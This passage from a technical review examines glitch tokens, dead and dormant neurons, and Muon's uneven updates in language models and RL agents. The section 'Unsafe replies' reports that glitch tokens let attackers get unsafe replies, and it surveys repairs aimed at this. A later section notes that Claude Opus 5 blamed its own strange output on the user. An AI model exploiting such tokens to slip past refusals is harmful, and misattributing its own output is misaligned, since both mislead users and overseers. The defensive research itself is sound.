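If a model translates a token correctly, the token must have appeared in its training data. The researcher also inferred that the unrecognised tokens were probably absent from the training data, which is harder to accept. One gambling phrase that all five models failed on every time has a norm of 207.7. If it had never occurred in training, its row should look like the 936 short ones. More likely, training changed the row a great deal without teaching the models what the phrase means.

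### Possible reasons for the long rows

This could happen if a phrase occurs only in lists of similar spam. To predict the next item, a model needs to learn to recognise that the text is a spam list, but not what any particular phrase means.

Adam could also lengthen the rows of rare tokens. The gradient that it rescales is itself a running average, and if a token has been absent for a long time, both this average and that of the squared gradient have faded almost to zero. Suppose the token now occurs once, with gradient $g$. At the usual settings of 0.9 and 0.999, the first step for each entry in the row is

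$$\eta\,\frac{0.1\,g}{\sqrt{0.001\,g^2}} \approx 3.2\,\eta$$

in size, and the running average keeps pushing the same way for many steps afterwards. In total, the single occurrence moves the entry by about 32 times the learning rate, however weak the gradient was. With a learning rate of 0.0003, about 400 widely spaced occurrences that all pushed in the same direction would give a row of 2,880 entries a norm of 200. A common word gets gradients that partly cancel out, so it moves less per occurrence.

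Neither explanation has been tested, nor has the one involving weight decay. A reader objected that short rows are evidence of decay only if the model has separate input and output matrices and the developers applied decay to embeddings independently of the gradient. gpt-oss meets the first condition, but whether it meets the second depends on OpenAI's training settings. The same reader pointed out that many factors affect a row's norm, and called for experiments that remove them one at a time. Saved checkpoints or token counts from the training data would also help test the explanations.

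The rows for GPT-2's glitch tokens lie unusually close to the average row, so they don't readily explain the long rows in gpt-oss, which lie far from the average and point in more similar directions than ordinary rows do.

In 2026, OpenAI's models began producing gambling and pornography spam that was not in the prompt. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reports in *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026) that developers first noticed it in January, when GPT-5.3 was writing code with a very long context. In February, GPT-5.2 produced gambling advertisements in place of a tool call, without having searched the web. OpenAI's support staff acknowledged the problem on 25 July and expected future models to fix it, but from mid-August the spam appeared in the automatic titles of ordinary users' chats. 爱范儿 suspects that spam tokens in the vocabulary are the cause. If so, at least some of those tokens probably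 appeared in training, because training pushes an absent token's output row away from the model's internal states, which makes the model less likely to produce that token.

### From 556 tokens to 22,026

Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B. In their October 2026 paper on the repair method GlitchPatch, Tang and colleagues tested all 128,256 vocabulary entries of Llama 3 8B's successor, Llama 3.1 8B, and counted 22,026 glitch tokens, about 40 times as many.

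Different definitions explain most of the gap. Land and Bartolo ran their strict repetition test only on tokens with suspicious rows, whereas Tang and colleagues counted any token in the vocabulary that a model failed to repeat, spell or count the characters of. By this definition, 12% to 20% of the vocabulary fails in each of the ten models they tested, including these six:

| Model | Fails to repeat | Fails to repeat or spell | Fails any task | Share of vocabulary | Fails only at counting, as share of all failures |
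|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11,733 | 16,579 | 22,026 | 17.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10,049 | 13,488 | 15,878 | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21,740 | 29,560 | 36,045 | 13.8% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 23,464 | 35,152 | 48,287 | 18.4% | 27.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16,884 | 23,706 | 29,451 | 11.9% | 19.5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 3,058 | 4,400 | 6,240 | 19.5% | 29.5% |

Most of these tokens may not be under-trained. Across the ten models, 15% to 29% of them fail only at counting. A model receives a token as one row of numbers, without its letters, so it has to learn the token's length indirectly from other text. It can use a word correctly and still miscount its letters. Tang and colleagues reply that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the counting test, so the failures aren't simply due to models being bad at counting. This shows that letters are harder to count in some tokens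 than in others, but not that the harder tokens had less training.

Comparing the two Llama models suggests that a model's ability also affects how many tokens it fails on. The two share a tokenizer and largely the same training data, so a token that was rare for one was rare for the other. But the 70B model has 56% fewer tokens on which it fails only at counting. It has only 14% fewer repetition failures, so these may depend more on the tokens themselves.

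Even a repetition test alone gives a far higher count than Land and Bartolo's. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) reports that the chat version of Llama 2 7B failed to repeat 4,743 of 31,771 tokens in a test that used a single prompt. Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 in Llama 2 7B, and their full check of OLMo suggests that their search misses few tokens that meet their definition.

Fan and colleagues nevertheless describe glitch tokens as essentially untrained. One version of Mistral 7B had 2,539 glitch tokens and a later one had 1,020. They attribute the drop to better coverage in the training data, but the later model may also be better at following instructions. They also cite the finding that training a model on its glitch tokens repairs them, though such training would also help with a well-trained token that had never appeared in a spelling task.

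One of their own examples suggests otherwise. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 to spell "ispiele", it spelled "eximple". "Ispiele" is the end of "Beispiele", the German word for "examples", so the model had evidently learned something about the string's meaning but not its spelling. Other failures reveal less about what a model has learned. Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, describes a token, "Nameeee" with a space in front, that DeepSeek's models mistook for an emoji or a mathematical expression.

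### Errors in copying, answering and coding

These failures also affect more practical tasks. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models and used them in questions about named things, in sentences to copy and in names within computer code. The models answered 44% of the questions with relevant information, copied 40% of the sentences exactly and used 53% of the code names correctly. About 71% of the tokens caused a failure in at least one task. One model, asked about "fortawesome", described a game about building forts, but it correctly described an icon library when the name had a space in the middle.

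The experiment has no matching sample of normal tokens, so some of these failures could be due to obscure names or hard questions. The best evidence that the tokens themselves matter is that average accuracy rose from 45% to 68% when the group kept the text the same but split each glitch token into other tokens. The text after a glitch token also became slightly easier to predict, with the loss on the next 32 tokens falling by 3.8%.

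Glitch tokens had little effect on standard benchmarks. Only 1.9% of the questions contained one, though the share was 7.6% in HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The repair changed the input for 489 questions across the ten models, which corrected five answers and introduced two errors.

### Unsafe replies

Glitch tokens can also make models comply with harmful requests. In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) exploited such tokens and got unsafe replies 96.4% of the time on average. They also introduced GlitchEdit, a repair that lowered the unsafe rate to 2.9%, and GlitchQuiz, the three-task test later used for GlitchPatch. They reported their findings to nine affected companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

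In the GlitchPatch study, Tang and colleagues put glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model and got unsafe replies to only 23.4% of them. The rates were 31% for Mistral 7B, 22% for Qwen3.8-27B and 17% for Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-5.6-Terra judged the replies and agreed with human annotators on 93% of those the annotators checked.

The gap is probably due mainly to how the two studies chose their tokens and prompts. The first was designed to show that an attacker could exploit glitch tokens, which favours the tokens and prompts that work best. The second drew tokens at random from everything that failed the three tests, including tokens whose only fault was that the model miscounted their letters. Differences in models and judges may also have contributed. The 96.4% is therefore closer to what a determined attacker can achieve, and the 23.4% to the effect of a randomly chosen glitch token.

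Even the lower figure can't be attributed entirely to the tokens, because a model may comply with some harmful requests anyway, and the study doesn't report a rate for the same requests without glitch tokens. After GlitchPatch split the tokens differently, the unsafe rate fell to 6.1%. The visible text stayed the same, so about 17 percentage points of the original rate depended on how the tokenizer had divided that text.

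The first study also found that the tokens had similar effects across model families and tokenizers. This is hard to explain by under-training, because another tokenizer may split the same string into several tokens, each with its own row and training history. An odd string may be enough to weaken a model's refusals even when none of the rows involved is under-trained.

### Detection from uncertainty and activations

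Testing every token behaviourally takes many queries, so researchers have looked for signals inside the model that could narrow the search without relying on norms. One is uncertainty. When a model has to repeat a normal token, it gives that token nearly all the probability. If $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ coming next, the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

measures how widely the probability is spread. It is about 0.06 if one token has 99% and another 1%, and about 4.6 if 100 tokens are equally likely. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, search for the tokens with the highest entropy. Starting from a token with embedding row $e$, a nearby token with row $e'$ should have an entropy of roughly

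$$H(e') \approx H(e) + (e'-e)\cdot\nabla_e H$$

so the gradient can guide the search towards promising neighbours before the model has processed them. Wu and colleagues report that GlitchMiner found glitch tokens more accurately and with fewer queries than earlier methods in ten models from five families.

These are fresh gradients, so they give little evidence of a token's training history. The method also depends on the model being unsure. When asked to repeat SolidGoldMagikarp, ChatGPT answered "distribute", and if it was confident in that answer, its entropy would have been low.

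GlitchProber, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead trains a classifier to distinguish glitch tokens from normal ones by their activations, the internal values they produce in the model. Fan and colleagues found that in Mistral 7B the two kinds of token differ most in the later layers, and more in the feed-forward parts, which process each position separately, than in attention. But the classifier needs labelled examples, and what it learns to find depends on how they were labelled. If the labels come from a spelling test, it learns to find tokens that the model can't spell, whether or not their rows are under-trained.

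### Four ways to repair glitch tokens

The four published repairs change different parts of the system. For example, GlitchProber finds neurons that are active for at least 99% of normal tokens, or inactive for at least 99%, and corrects their values when a glitch token disturbs them. GlitchEdit blends the glitch token's embedding row with those of neighbouring normal tokens. GlitchCleaner adds small trained matrices (less than 0.1% of the model's size) to some layers and switches them on only when the prompt contains a known glitch token.

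GlitchPatch leaves the model alone and replaces the glitch token with a sequence of normal tokens that spell the same text. For each glitch token it ranks the possible sequences by how often their parts fail in simple tests, tries up to eight of them and keeps the best one if it passes a separate set of checks. Tang and colleagues compared all four on the same models:

| Repair | Glitch tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken | Added response time | Unsafe replies (23.4% before) |
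|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | 24.6% | 0.024% | 9.2% | 21.2% |
| GlitchEdit | 58.4% | 0.012% | None | 8.8% |
| GlitchCleaner | 70.7% | 0.046% | 1.0% | 15.6% |
| GlitchPatch | 85.1% | 0% | Under 0.1% | 6.1% |

The first three columns of results are averages over ten models, and the last is an average over three. GlitchPatch never replaces normal tokens, so it can't break them. But it can't fix a glitch token with no alternative spelling in the vocabulary, which rules out 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B. Its replacement table also needs rebuilding whenever the model's weights change.

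GlitchCleaner fixes more tokens than GlitchEdit but prevents fewer unsafe replies. So whether a model fails to repeat, spell or count a token seems to be a poor guide to how dangerous the token is.

The GlitchPatch team ran this comparison itself, and some of its results differ sharply from earlier ones. Fan and colleagues reported that GlitchCleaner fixed 87% of repetition failures in five models, against 50% for GlitchProber. But they trained GlitchCleaner on the same tokens and prompt they tested it with, so the result partly measures memorisation. Tang and colleagues tested GlitchPatch's replacements with different prompts from the ones they used to choose them.

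GlitchProber's side effects are disputed even more. Fan and colleagues' version cut the speed of Llama 2 7B from 66 tokens per second to 12, and Yi-6B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 41 to 11. Tang and colleagues measured a delay of about 9% and almost no loss on benchmarks. The two groups used different models and implementations, so it is hard to say how much the method would slow a model or reduce its accuracy in practice.

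The repairs also give some evidence about the cause of the failures. Tang and colleagues tried replacing each glitch token with its individual characters or bytes, which removes its embedding row from the computation. Even with no limit on length, this fixed only 48% to 54% of the glitch tokens in three models. An under-trained row can't be the only problem for the rest, although a long run of single characters is also unusual input and may itself cause errors. GlitchPatch fixed 85% to 89% in the same three models, so the models can handle most of the strings when they are split into suitable pieces.

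### Reports about GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5

Tang and colleagues write that glitch tokens persist in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. Their evidence for GPT-5 is the translation test, which used specific tokens. For GPT-6, they cite a user's bug report about ChatGPT repeating tokens in an endless loop, but such loops can happen without a glitch token.

*Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes a short message of ordinary words and punctuation that often makes Opus 5 produce long, strange texts. When asked about these texts afterwards, the model attributes them to the user. Hruss suspects that the model treats the message as an unfinished document and continues it, as language models do before their developers train them to hold conversations. Some readers reproduced the effect, but others couldn't, or could do so only through the developer interface.

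*I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”* (Austin's Nerdy Things, 2026) measured a closely related failure in more than 1,300 calls to the model. A message of three unspaced dashes, which makes a dividing line in Markdown, produced 1,326 tokens of output on average. When sent two dashes, which have no such meaning, the model usually pointed out that the message looked empty. The HTML tag for a dividing line didn't trigger the effect either. When the message ended partway through a document header, the model continued from the user's last characters.

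Through Anthropic's own interface, the three dashes produced a document in 7 to 10 of 12 attempts. After the blogger added an instruction telling the model it was chatting with a user, this fell to 0 of 24. Dividing lines are very common in documents, so under-training is an unlikely cause. The model seems to process the message as the start of a document. In one run it also looped, writing "Done." 27 times and "Final." 23 times, although the input contained no rare token.

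## Neurons that seldom fire: OPT language models and reinforcement learning agents

An embedding row belongs to a known token, so an auditor can put that token in a prompt and see how the model handles it. Neurons inside the model don't have known tokens attached to them, so an auditor can't test them this way or look up a word count for them. Auditors usually measure how often a neuron activates instead. This is easy to do, but a low count is weak evidence about whether training reached the neuron.

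### Dead neurons in OPT

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) made the best-known count of neurons that seldom fire, in *Neurons in Large Language Models*. They examined OPT, a family of open models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion weights. They looked at the neurons in the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process one text position at a time. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron's output is either positive or exactly zero, and at zero it adds nothing to the model's internal state. Researchers therefore don't have to choose a threshold for when a neuron counts as firing.

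The group ran more than 20 million tokens through the OPT models, including Wikipedia, Reddit, program code, legal texts and medical abstracts, and called a neuron dead if it never fired. In some layers of the 66B model, over 70% of the neurons were dead. The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them.

Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly handle simple features such as individual words, and that these are limited enough in number for a large model to have neurons dedicated to single features. In the 66B model they found 5,351 neurons that respond to just a few tokens, usually variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". In the layers with the most dead neurons, the remaining neurons also fired least often.

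But if many neurons respond to a single word, some of the dead ones may respond to a word or phrase that the sample didn't contain. Voita and colleagues left open whether the dead neurons can't fire at all or respond only to very rare patterns. They also found neurons that fire only at the first few positions of a text, regardless of its subject. An auditor who skipped the opening tokens of each text would count these as dead too.

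### How much text is enough

Suppose a neuron fires on average once in $N$ tokens. The probability that it stays silent throughout a sample of $n$ tokens is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{n} \approx e^{-n/N}$$

In a sample of 20 million tokens, a neuron that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a 14% chance of looking dead, and one that fires once in 100 million has an 82% chance. Yet in a training run of 100 billion tokens, the rarer neuron would fire about 1,000 times, and each time it could receive a gradient. To reduce the chance that it looks dead to below 5%, the auditor needs about 300 million tokens.

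The formula assumes that firings are spread evenly, so it underestimates the risk of missing a neuron whose firings are clustered. For such neurons, the variety of documents in the sample matters more than the number of tokens. A chess neuron might fire 50 times in one article about chess and then stay silent for thousands of articles. If it fires once in 10 million tokens on average, such an article appears only once in 500 million tokens, and the chance that a 20-million-token sample misses it is 96%, rather than the 14% the formula gives.

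The same difficulty arises in training sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into separate features. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that counts from a single batch often mark rare features as dead, and uses windows of 10 to 50 million tokens instead.

The less often a neuron normally fires, the longer it must stay silent before the silence suggests that it has become inactive. Farias and Jozefiak (2024), in *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning*, use a hypothesis test to judge whether a neuron has been silent for too long. A neuron that normally fires on 10% of examples has less than a 1% chance of staying silent for 44 examples in a row. For a neuron that normally fires on 0.1% of examples, it takes about 4,600 silent examples to reach the same level of confidence. They prove that using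 a single cut-off for all neurons can lead to far more errors than fitting the cut-off to each neuron's own rate. Their method estimates that rate from the neuron's earlier firing during training, a record that someone who has only downloaded the finished model doesn't have.

### When silent neurons fell silent

Even a neuron that really is dead at the end of training may have received plenty of training signal earlier. In *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, Wild and Anderson (2024) followed a six-layer language model with 32,768 neurons per layer throughout training. At each stage they checked which neurons fired at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens.

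| Layer | Active on an average token, at the end | Active in a batch, at the end | Active in the first training batch | Active at first, silent at the end | Silent at first, active at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 13.3% | 97.0% | 83.8% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 79.3% | 93.2% | 15.6% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 71.0% | 90.9% | 22.5% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 73.0% | 89.0% | 20.2% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 86.1% | 88.2% | 10.6% | 8.5% |
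| 6 | 3.0% | 95.6% | 87.5% | 3.8% | 12.2% |

The first layer resembles the early layers of OPT, with 87% of its neurons silent at the end. But nearly all of those had fired in the first batch, so gradients could reach them at least at the start. The best candidates for untrained neurons are those that were silent at the start and at the end. By subtraction, they make up 0.3% to 7% of each layer, and some of them may have been active in between. If OPT's neurons had a similar history, which nobody can check from the finished weights, most of its dead neurons would have received some training.

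The last column contains neurons that started firing during training, which can happen when the layers below them change. Some training methods can also revive neurons directly. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) describes a penalty that keeps the weight vectors of a layer's neurons roughly at right angles to one another. The penalty acts on the weights themselves, so it can rotate a dead neuron's weight vector until the neuron fires again.

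Other evidence suggests that revival is rare. In an image classifier trained with a penalty on large weights, *Maxwell's Demon at Work* found that over 90% of the neurons that fell silent at any point were dead at the end of training, and over 99% with the Adam optimiser. Most revivals came when the learning rate dropped, and most of the revived neurons soon died again. Part of the disagreement may come from how dead neurons are counted. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* counts a neuron as dead only if it is silent on the whole training set. A single batch of 8,192 tokens has a 37% chance of missing a neuron that fires on average once in 8,192 tokens, so some of Wild and Anderson's revived neurons may never have been dead.

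Wild and Anderson also tested whether the silent neurons mattered. After 50,000 of a million training steps, they permanently switched off every neuron that was silent in one batch, about 30% of the total. The model reached the same accuracy as without this change, but its performance collapsed when they switched off a random 30% instead. So the silent neurons weren't needed from then on, though they may have been useful earlier. When they trained a new model with only as many neurons in each layer as the first had ended up using, it performed substantially worse, and a similar share of its neurons were silent.

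### Newer models have no clean zero

Most recent language models, including Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral, use an activation function called SwiGLU instead of ReLU, according to *Prox* (2026). Each neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, $u$ and $g$, and outputs

$$u \cdot \mathrm{SiLU}(g), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(g)=\frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}$$

For $g=-5$, ReLU would give 0 with a slope of 0. SiLU gives about −0.03, with a slope of about the same size, so the neuron still passes on a small signal and can still learn. The factor $u$ can make that signal large: with $g=-5$ and $u=20$, the output is −0.67, about twice as far from zero as the output for $g=0.5$ and $u=1$. An auditor therefore has to choose a threshold below which a neuron counts as silent, and the share of silent neurons depends on that choice.

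Negative values of $g$ can't all be treated as "off", as Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) showed in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*. In versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen3 with seven or eight billion weights, they picked the neurons whose values of $g$ were distributed least like a bell curve and set only the negative values to zero. Doing this to 2% of the neurons in each layer doubled the perplexity of Llama and Mistral, and doing it to 5% doubled Qwen's. Choosing neurons at random did far less damage. When the 1% of neurons with the least bell-shaped distributions were altered this way, the models became much worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

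Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, used zero as the cutoff for inactivity in BLOOMZ-7B, a multilingual model with a smooth activation function. They gave it the same factual questions in ten languages and noted which neurons were at or below zero on the last token in all ten. Fewer than 10% of those neurons stayed inactive across all the questions. When the group looked at every token of a question, fewer than 0.8% stayed inactive throughout. They warn that pruning neurons that look inactive could damage the model.

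Activation functions that output exact zeros haven't disappeared altogether. *Training nGPT* (2026) compared SwiGLU with squared ReLU, which outputs zero for every negative input, in models of up to 30 billion weights. Training losses with the two functions differed by at most about 1%, and SwiGLU was up to 5% slower, so developers still have a reason to consider squared ReLU.

### Dormant neurons in reinforcement learning

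Most of the work on scoring inactive neurons comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers. DQN, for example, learns to play Atari video games by predicting how many points each move will eventually bring. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that more and more neurons become inactive as such agents train. To measure this, they average the absolute value of each neuron's output over a set of inputs. If $a_i$ is that average for neuron $i$ in a layer of $H$ neurons, the neuron's score is

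$$s_i = \frac{a_i}{(a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_H)/H}$$

so a neuron with a score of 1 is exactly as active as the average for its layer. A neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold $\tau$. For example, if four neurons have average outputs of 4, 3.9, 0.1 and 0, the layer's average is 2 and their scores are 2, 1.95, 0.05 and 0. With $\tau=0.1$ the last two are dormant, and with $\tau=0$ only the last one is.

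Sokar and colleagues trace the problem mainly to moving targets, because DQN learns partly from its own predictions, which keep changing. They reproduced the effect in an image classifier, where the number of dormant neurons fell during training with fixed labels but rose when they reshuffled the labels from time to time. Language models normally learn from text that doesn't change, so one shouldn't expect the same rise, although the optimiser can also cause them to lose neurons, as Muon shows. When their tasks do change, language models can lose many neurons. Farias and Jozefiak trained small language models on a series of tasks, each with a reshuffled vocabulary. On average, 0.06% of the neurons were inactive at any given step, compared with 33% in a version 16 times larger.

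The group's remedy, ReDo, regularly gives dormant neurons new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so that the agent's output hardly changes. On 17 Atari games, it improved DQN more than weight decay or regular resets of a whole layer did. Resetting random neurons or the most active ones made performance collapse. Sokar and colleagues also found that dormant neurons tended to stay dormant and that removing them did not hurt performance. In these fairly simple networks, low activation was a good guide to which neurons could be removed.

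### A score based on gradients

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, argue that the important thing is whether a neuron can still learn. Their score, GraMa, has the same form but replaces $a_i$ with $b_i$, the average size of the loss gradient at the neuron's output:

$$G_i = \frac{b_i}{(b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_H)/H}$$

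ReGraMa, the matching reset method, works like ReDo but resets the neurons with low $G$.

According to a theorem by Liu and colleagues, any neuron with $s=0$ in a plain ReLU network also has $G=0$, because ReLU's zero slope blocks the gradient. But their proof uses the gradient before ReLU, while the formula for $G$ uses the gradient at the neuron's output, and the two can differ. Suppose a neuron outputs 0, has one outgoing weight of 2, and the loss rises by 3 for each unit added to the sum that this weight feeds. The gradient at the neuron's output is then 6, although none of it reaches the incoming weights. So the theorem is correct only if $G$ uses the gradient before ReLU.

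The theorem also covers only exact zeros, so it doesn't rule out a large gradient for a neuron with a score of 0.01. The converse is false, because an active neuron can have a zero gradient, for instance when the network already fits the data perfectly.

Liu and colleagues name three designs in which activation is a poor guide to learning:

- **Parallel branches.** Many networks add the outputs of several branches before applying the activation function. If one branch contributes 5 and the other −5, the sum is 0 and the position looks inactive, although both branches are working.
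- **Functions other than ReLU.** Leaky ReLU multiplies negative sums by a small number such as 0.01. A sum of −3 becomes −0.03, which looks almost silent, but the neuron still gets a gradient.
- **Normalisation.** A normalisation layer subtracts the layer's average and rescales the rest, so each value depends on all the other neurons. If every neuron in a layer outputs 4, all the normalised values are 0.

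### The Dog Walk comparison

Liu and colleagues compared activation and gradient scores on BRO-net, an agent with parallel branches and normalisation, as it learned to make a simulated dog walk. They ranked its neurons by each score and checked which ones each method reset. ReDo did not reset neurons with low gradients, but it reset many with low activation and high gradients. It also reset some that ranked high on both.

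This shows that the two scores disagree, but not that GraMa is right, because the comparison uses the gradient itself to define which neurons can still learn. The agents' performance after the resets is a fairer test. The table gives averages over three runs, relative to the same agent without resets. CBP is an older method that multiplies a neuron's activation by the size of its outgoing weights (Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling, 2026, *Load Balancing Neurons*).

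| Method | Humanoid stand | Humanoid run | Dog stand | Dog walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReGraMa (gradient) | 1.21 | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| ReDo (activation) | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| CBP (activation and outgoing weights) | 1.18 | 0.99 | 1.06 | 1.09 |

On Dog Walk, ReGraMa improved the agent by 8% and ReDo made it 6% worse. But CBP did as well as ReGraMa there without using gradients, so ReDo may have done worse partly because it ignores what happens to a neuron's output afterwards. With three runs per method, small differences mean little. In a separate pruning test on the same task, removing the neurons that GraMa flagged barely reduced the agent's performance.

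Image classifiers offer some independent support. When Liu and colleagues trained a plain ReLU network on a growing number of image classes, ReDo and ReGraMa helped about equally. In a similar test by Robine and colleagues on ResNet-18, which has parallel branches, ReDo did worse than no resets. They also point out that a ReLU neuron that fires on nearly every input is almost as limited as a dead one, because it passes on its weighted sum unchanged. Neither a high activation nor a steady gradient would reveal this. In another of their tests, ReDo left almost no silent neurons, but many others still fired almost constantly.

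### Using these scores in an audit

Both scores depend on the inputs. In *PRIME*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2026) trained one network to control three drones and found that whether a neuron counted as dormant depended on which drone's observations they fed in. In the layers used to choose actions, 5% to 18% of the neurons were dormant for some drones but not for others. In one of those layers, about 45% of the neurons were dormant but only 17% had low gradients, so at least 62% of the dormant neurons were still getting a noticeable gradient.

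That last figure is less reliable than it looks because Qiu and colleagues used very different thresholds for the two measures. They counted a neuron as dormant if its activation was below 50% of the layer's average, but as lacking a gradient only if its gradient was below 8% of the average. The second group would probably be smaller even if the two measures agreed well.

He and Liu (2025), in *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that the loss gradient can be zero even for a neuron that is strongly active. They use the gradient of the network's outputs instead of the loss gradient, and reset a neuron only if both this gradient and its activation are low. This is a sensible precaution before overwriting a neuron, but a neuron that responds to chess would still score low on both measures if it were tested on news articles.

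GraMa's main limitation for an auditor is that it measures the gradient on current data, not past training signal or importance. A converged neuron can have a low score even though the model depends on it. A high score doesn't prove that a neuron was well trained, because the near-zero embedding rows that had almost certainly never had a training signal produced enormous gradients as soon as further training used their tokens. GraMa also divides by the layer's average, so it can't reveal a layer in which every neuron learned equally little.

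Liu and colleagues designed the score to decide which neurons to reset during training, a decision that depends little on the neurons' past. To turn the score into a gradient history, a developer would have to keep a running total of each neuron's undivided gradient. Without that record, an auditor who finds a silent neuron can't tell whether it never learned anything, stopped being useful early on, or responds to an input missing from the test data. Anyone who prunes silent neurons to defend against backdoors is assuming the third explanation.

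## Neurons that the Muon optimiser stopped updating: Rnj-1 and Laguna-XS.2

In June 2026, Dewulf and colleagues at Tilde Research published measurements of which neurons stopped learning, and when, in language models they had trained with Muon. Some neurons had very small updates from early in training and never recovered. The group traced this to the way Muon calculates its steps. They then looked for similar neurons in two released models, Rnj-1 and Laguna-XS.2, for which they had no training records.

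Muon is now commonly used. The neural network library PyTorch includes it, and Dewulf and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2.5 as large models that use it.

### How Muon changes a weight matrix

Adam rescales the gradient of each weight separately, whereas Muon rescales the gradient of a whole matrix at once. It first keeps a running average of recent gradients, called the momentum:

$$M_t = \beta M_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,G_t$$

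Here $G_t$ is the matrix's gradient at step $t$, and $\beta$ is typically 0.95. Any matrix has a singular value decomposition, $M = U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $V$ are directions in the matrix's input, and the columns of $U$ are the matching directions in its output. $\Sigma$ contains the singular values, which measure how strongly $M$ connects each pair. Muon sets all of them to 1 and takes the result as its step:

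$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, U V^\top$$

If the momentum has singular values of 100 and 1, plain gradient descent moves the weights 100 times as far in the first direction as in the second, while Muon moves them equally far in both.

Developers usually apply Muon only to the hidden-layer matrices and keep Adam for the embeddings, as in most of the models in *Spectral Lens* (2026). Using Muon therefore doesn't usually change how an auditor should interpret embedding rows.

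### Leverage scores

Equal singular values don't guarantee equal rows. In the matrix that feeds a layer's neurons, each row contains one neuron's incoming weights, so the length of a row in $UV^\top$ determines how far that neuron moves. The square of this length is the row's leverage score:

$$\ell_i = \lVert (UV^\top)_i \rVert^2 = \lVert U_i \rVert^2$$

In a matrix with $m$ rows and fewer columns, $n$, the scores normally add up to $n$, so the average is $n/m$. Here is an example with four neurons and two inputs, where the average is 0.50:

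| Neuron | Row in the momentum | Row in the update | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.707, 0) | 0.50 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.995) | 0.99 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (0.707, 0) | 0.50 |
| 4 | (0, 0.1) | (0, 0.0995) | 0.01 |

The two columns of this momentum matrix are at right angles, so setting the singular values to 1 means dividing each column by its length, $\sqrt{2}$ for the first and $\sqrt{1.01}$ for the second. Neuron 4 has a tenth of neuron 2's gradient and gets a tenth of the update. Neuron 1's gradient is the same size as neuron 2's, but neuron 1 moves less because it shares its direction with neuron 3.

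Adam would divide each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size. If the gradients were steady, neuron 4 would move about as far as the others. Adam equalises the updates less well when gradients are noisy. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) predicts that AdamW will move a seldom-used expert less than a busy one, because the seldom-used expert's gradient fluctuates more from step to step. Muon gives every expert's matrices an update of about the same size, however many tokens the expert receives. Muon can therefore reduce the imbalance between experts while leaving a large imbalance between neurons within a single matrix.

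This second imbalance can arise only in matrices with more rows than columns. In a square or wide matrix, all rows of $UV^\top$ have length 1 (provided that no singular value is zero). In practice their lengths differ slightly, because Muon approximates $UV^\top$ with a few matrix multiplications. *MeqMuon* (2026) measured this error. The tall matrices in a language model are mainly those that feed the feed-forward neurons. Models with SwiGLU have two per layer, the up and gate matrices, which compute the sums $u$ and $g$ for each neuron.

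### How a neuron stops learning

Dewulf and colleagues proved an upper limit on a row's leverage:

$$\ell_i \le \frac{\lVert M_i \rVert^2}{\sigma_n^2}$$

where $M_i$ is the neuron's row in the momentum and $\sigma_n$ the smallest singular value. For neuron 4 in the example, the limit is $0.01/1.01$, or 0.0099, which is exactly its leverage.

The neurons at risk are those with a small gradient in directions where other neurons have a large one. A small gradient alone doesn't put a neuron at risk. If neuron 2's row were also (1, 0), neuron 4 would be the only one with a gradient in the second direction, $\sigma_n$ would be 0.1, and the limit would rise to 1. Muon would then give neuron 4 the largest update of the four.

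Small updates can then keep the gradient small. The gradient for a neuron's outgoing weights is proportional to its activation, and the gradient for its incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weights. If the activation and the outgoing weights are both small, both sets of weights learn slowly. Dewulf and colleagues also found uneven updates to the outgoing weights, which they suspect result from the uneven updates to the incoming weights.

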